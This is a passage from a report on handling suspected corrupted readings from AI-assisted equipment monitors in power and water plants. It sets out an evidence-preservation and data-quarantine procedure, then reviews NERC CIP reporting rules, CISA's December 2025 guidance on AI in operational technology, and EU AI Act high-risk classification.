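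2. Preserve the evidence before repairing or restarting anything. Copy the monitor's own history, the database records, the saved model inputs, the access logs and the controller's program, and note who made each copy and when. The monitor comes first, because small devices often overwrite their oldest records. Restoring a backup straight away, as Braham reportedly did, may be right for a city's water supply but can erase the only trace of a change.
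3. List every other reading that took the same route, and treat those as doubtful too.
4. Measure again by a route that avoids the suspect equipment, with a handheld instrument or a laboratory sample. Then compare the monitor, the database and the model's input in turn to find where the values first differ.
5. Quarantine the data. Mark the readings as doubtful without deleting them, and keep them out of retraining and baselines.
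6. Report the incident to management, the supplier and, where the rules or common sense call for it, the authorities.

The quarantine should begin on the last date when an independent measurement agreed with the monitor, which may be long before anyone noticed a problem. If a laboratory result matched on 10 January and the next one, on 12 July, did not, the doubtful period is 183 days, or 1,098 sets of gas values at six readings a day. If the supplier retrained the model during that time, the owner should restore the version from before 10 January. Engineers should also reopen every decision they based on those readings, starting with postponed maintenance.

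Crews need to practice manual operation. CISA and its partner agencies warn in their December 2025 guidance that staff who depend on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails. An annual exercise, in which a crew runs a pumping station from its local gauges for a shift, would show whether the gauges work and whether the crew can still find them.

Staff can return the monitor to normal use once they have found and corrected the cause and two independent measurements agree with its readings. If they never find the cause, replacing the monitor and reloading the gateway from a verified copy is safer than waiting to see whether the problem returns.

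### Reporting under the North American grid standards

Grid companies in North America must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves. They do not have to prove an attack before they report it. Georgoulis explains in *Cyber Security Incidents*, an article for the body that oversees the standards in Texas, that the definition of an incident covers a "malicious act or suspicious event" that disrupts, or attempts to disrupt, a grid computer system. Under CIP-008-6, a company must report to E-ISAC and CISA within one hour of determining that a reportable incident has occurred, or by the end of the next day for an attempt.

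NERC received only one qualifying report in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *CIP* (2026). Incidents may be rare, or companies may seldom classify an odd reading as suspicious. Many gas monitors may also fall outside the definition. Owners of equipment the standards do not cover can still report voluntarily to CISA or the FBI.

The other CIP standards protect computers and connections more than the accuracy of readings. CIP-012-2 covers monitoring data in transit between control centres, and was due to take effect on 1 July 2026, according to Certrec's *Most Significant NERC CIP Updates for 2026*. A gas reading takes a different route, from a transformer to a maintenance database. In *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), FERC approved 11 modified standards to accommodate virtualization, which means running several virtual computers on one physical machine. Troutman Energy Report's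 *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives their effective date as 1 April 2028. These standards do not set requirements for reviewing an AI health assessment.

The standards may change further. According to Georgoulis in *CIP Roadmap*, the roadmap NERC published in January 2026 identifies systems the standards class as "low impact" as a growing share of what the grid depends on. These systems currently face lighter requirements.

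### The joint guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, CISA published voluntary guidance written with other US agencies and agencies from six other countries. The agencies recommend keeping people in important decisions and putting advice from a passive system, such as a maintenance model, through the plant's existing process for approving changes. They advise owners to keep timestamped logs of inputs and outputs, and to train staff to check the AI against other sensors or their own senses. They also advise owners to set the level of performance below which the plant goes back to working without AI, and to add AI failures to their incident plans. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these plants.

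This supports most of the procedure above, but it leaves owners to decide who may overrule the model and when a new measurement is compulsory. The agencies recommend attacking the AI system in tests but do not mention testing its reviewers. In their worked example, a fictional project to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, the stated risk of an AI error is premature replacement. An owner who copied the example would overlook the risk that a generator the model rates healthy then fails.

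### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse the output and stay alert to automation bias. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amendment effective 27 July moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review confirms that the delay includes critical infrastructure.

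Most condition-monitoring systems will probably fall outside the high-risk class. The European Commission's draft examples treat predictive maintenance as a precaution, not a safety component, because the plant can operate safely without it. They treat a system that warns a grid control centre of likely outages the same way. But an AI system that serves as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network meets the definition. The Commission separately lists a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions such as shutdown procedures. An owner whose health assessments feed directly into shutdown decisions should take legal advice before assuming the maintenance example applies.

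The classification is not final, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, and a final version is expected by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*. A system on the high-risk list that qualifies for an exception still needs a documented assessment and an entry in a public database.

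In the outage example, the Commission notes that a wrong warning does not itself cause an outage, but it does not discuss cases where the AI fails to warn. The Commission's reasoning depends on the AI being one safeguard among several. That reasoning is weaker if an owner stops laboratory sampling because the model seems reliable.
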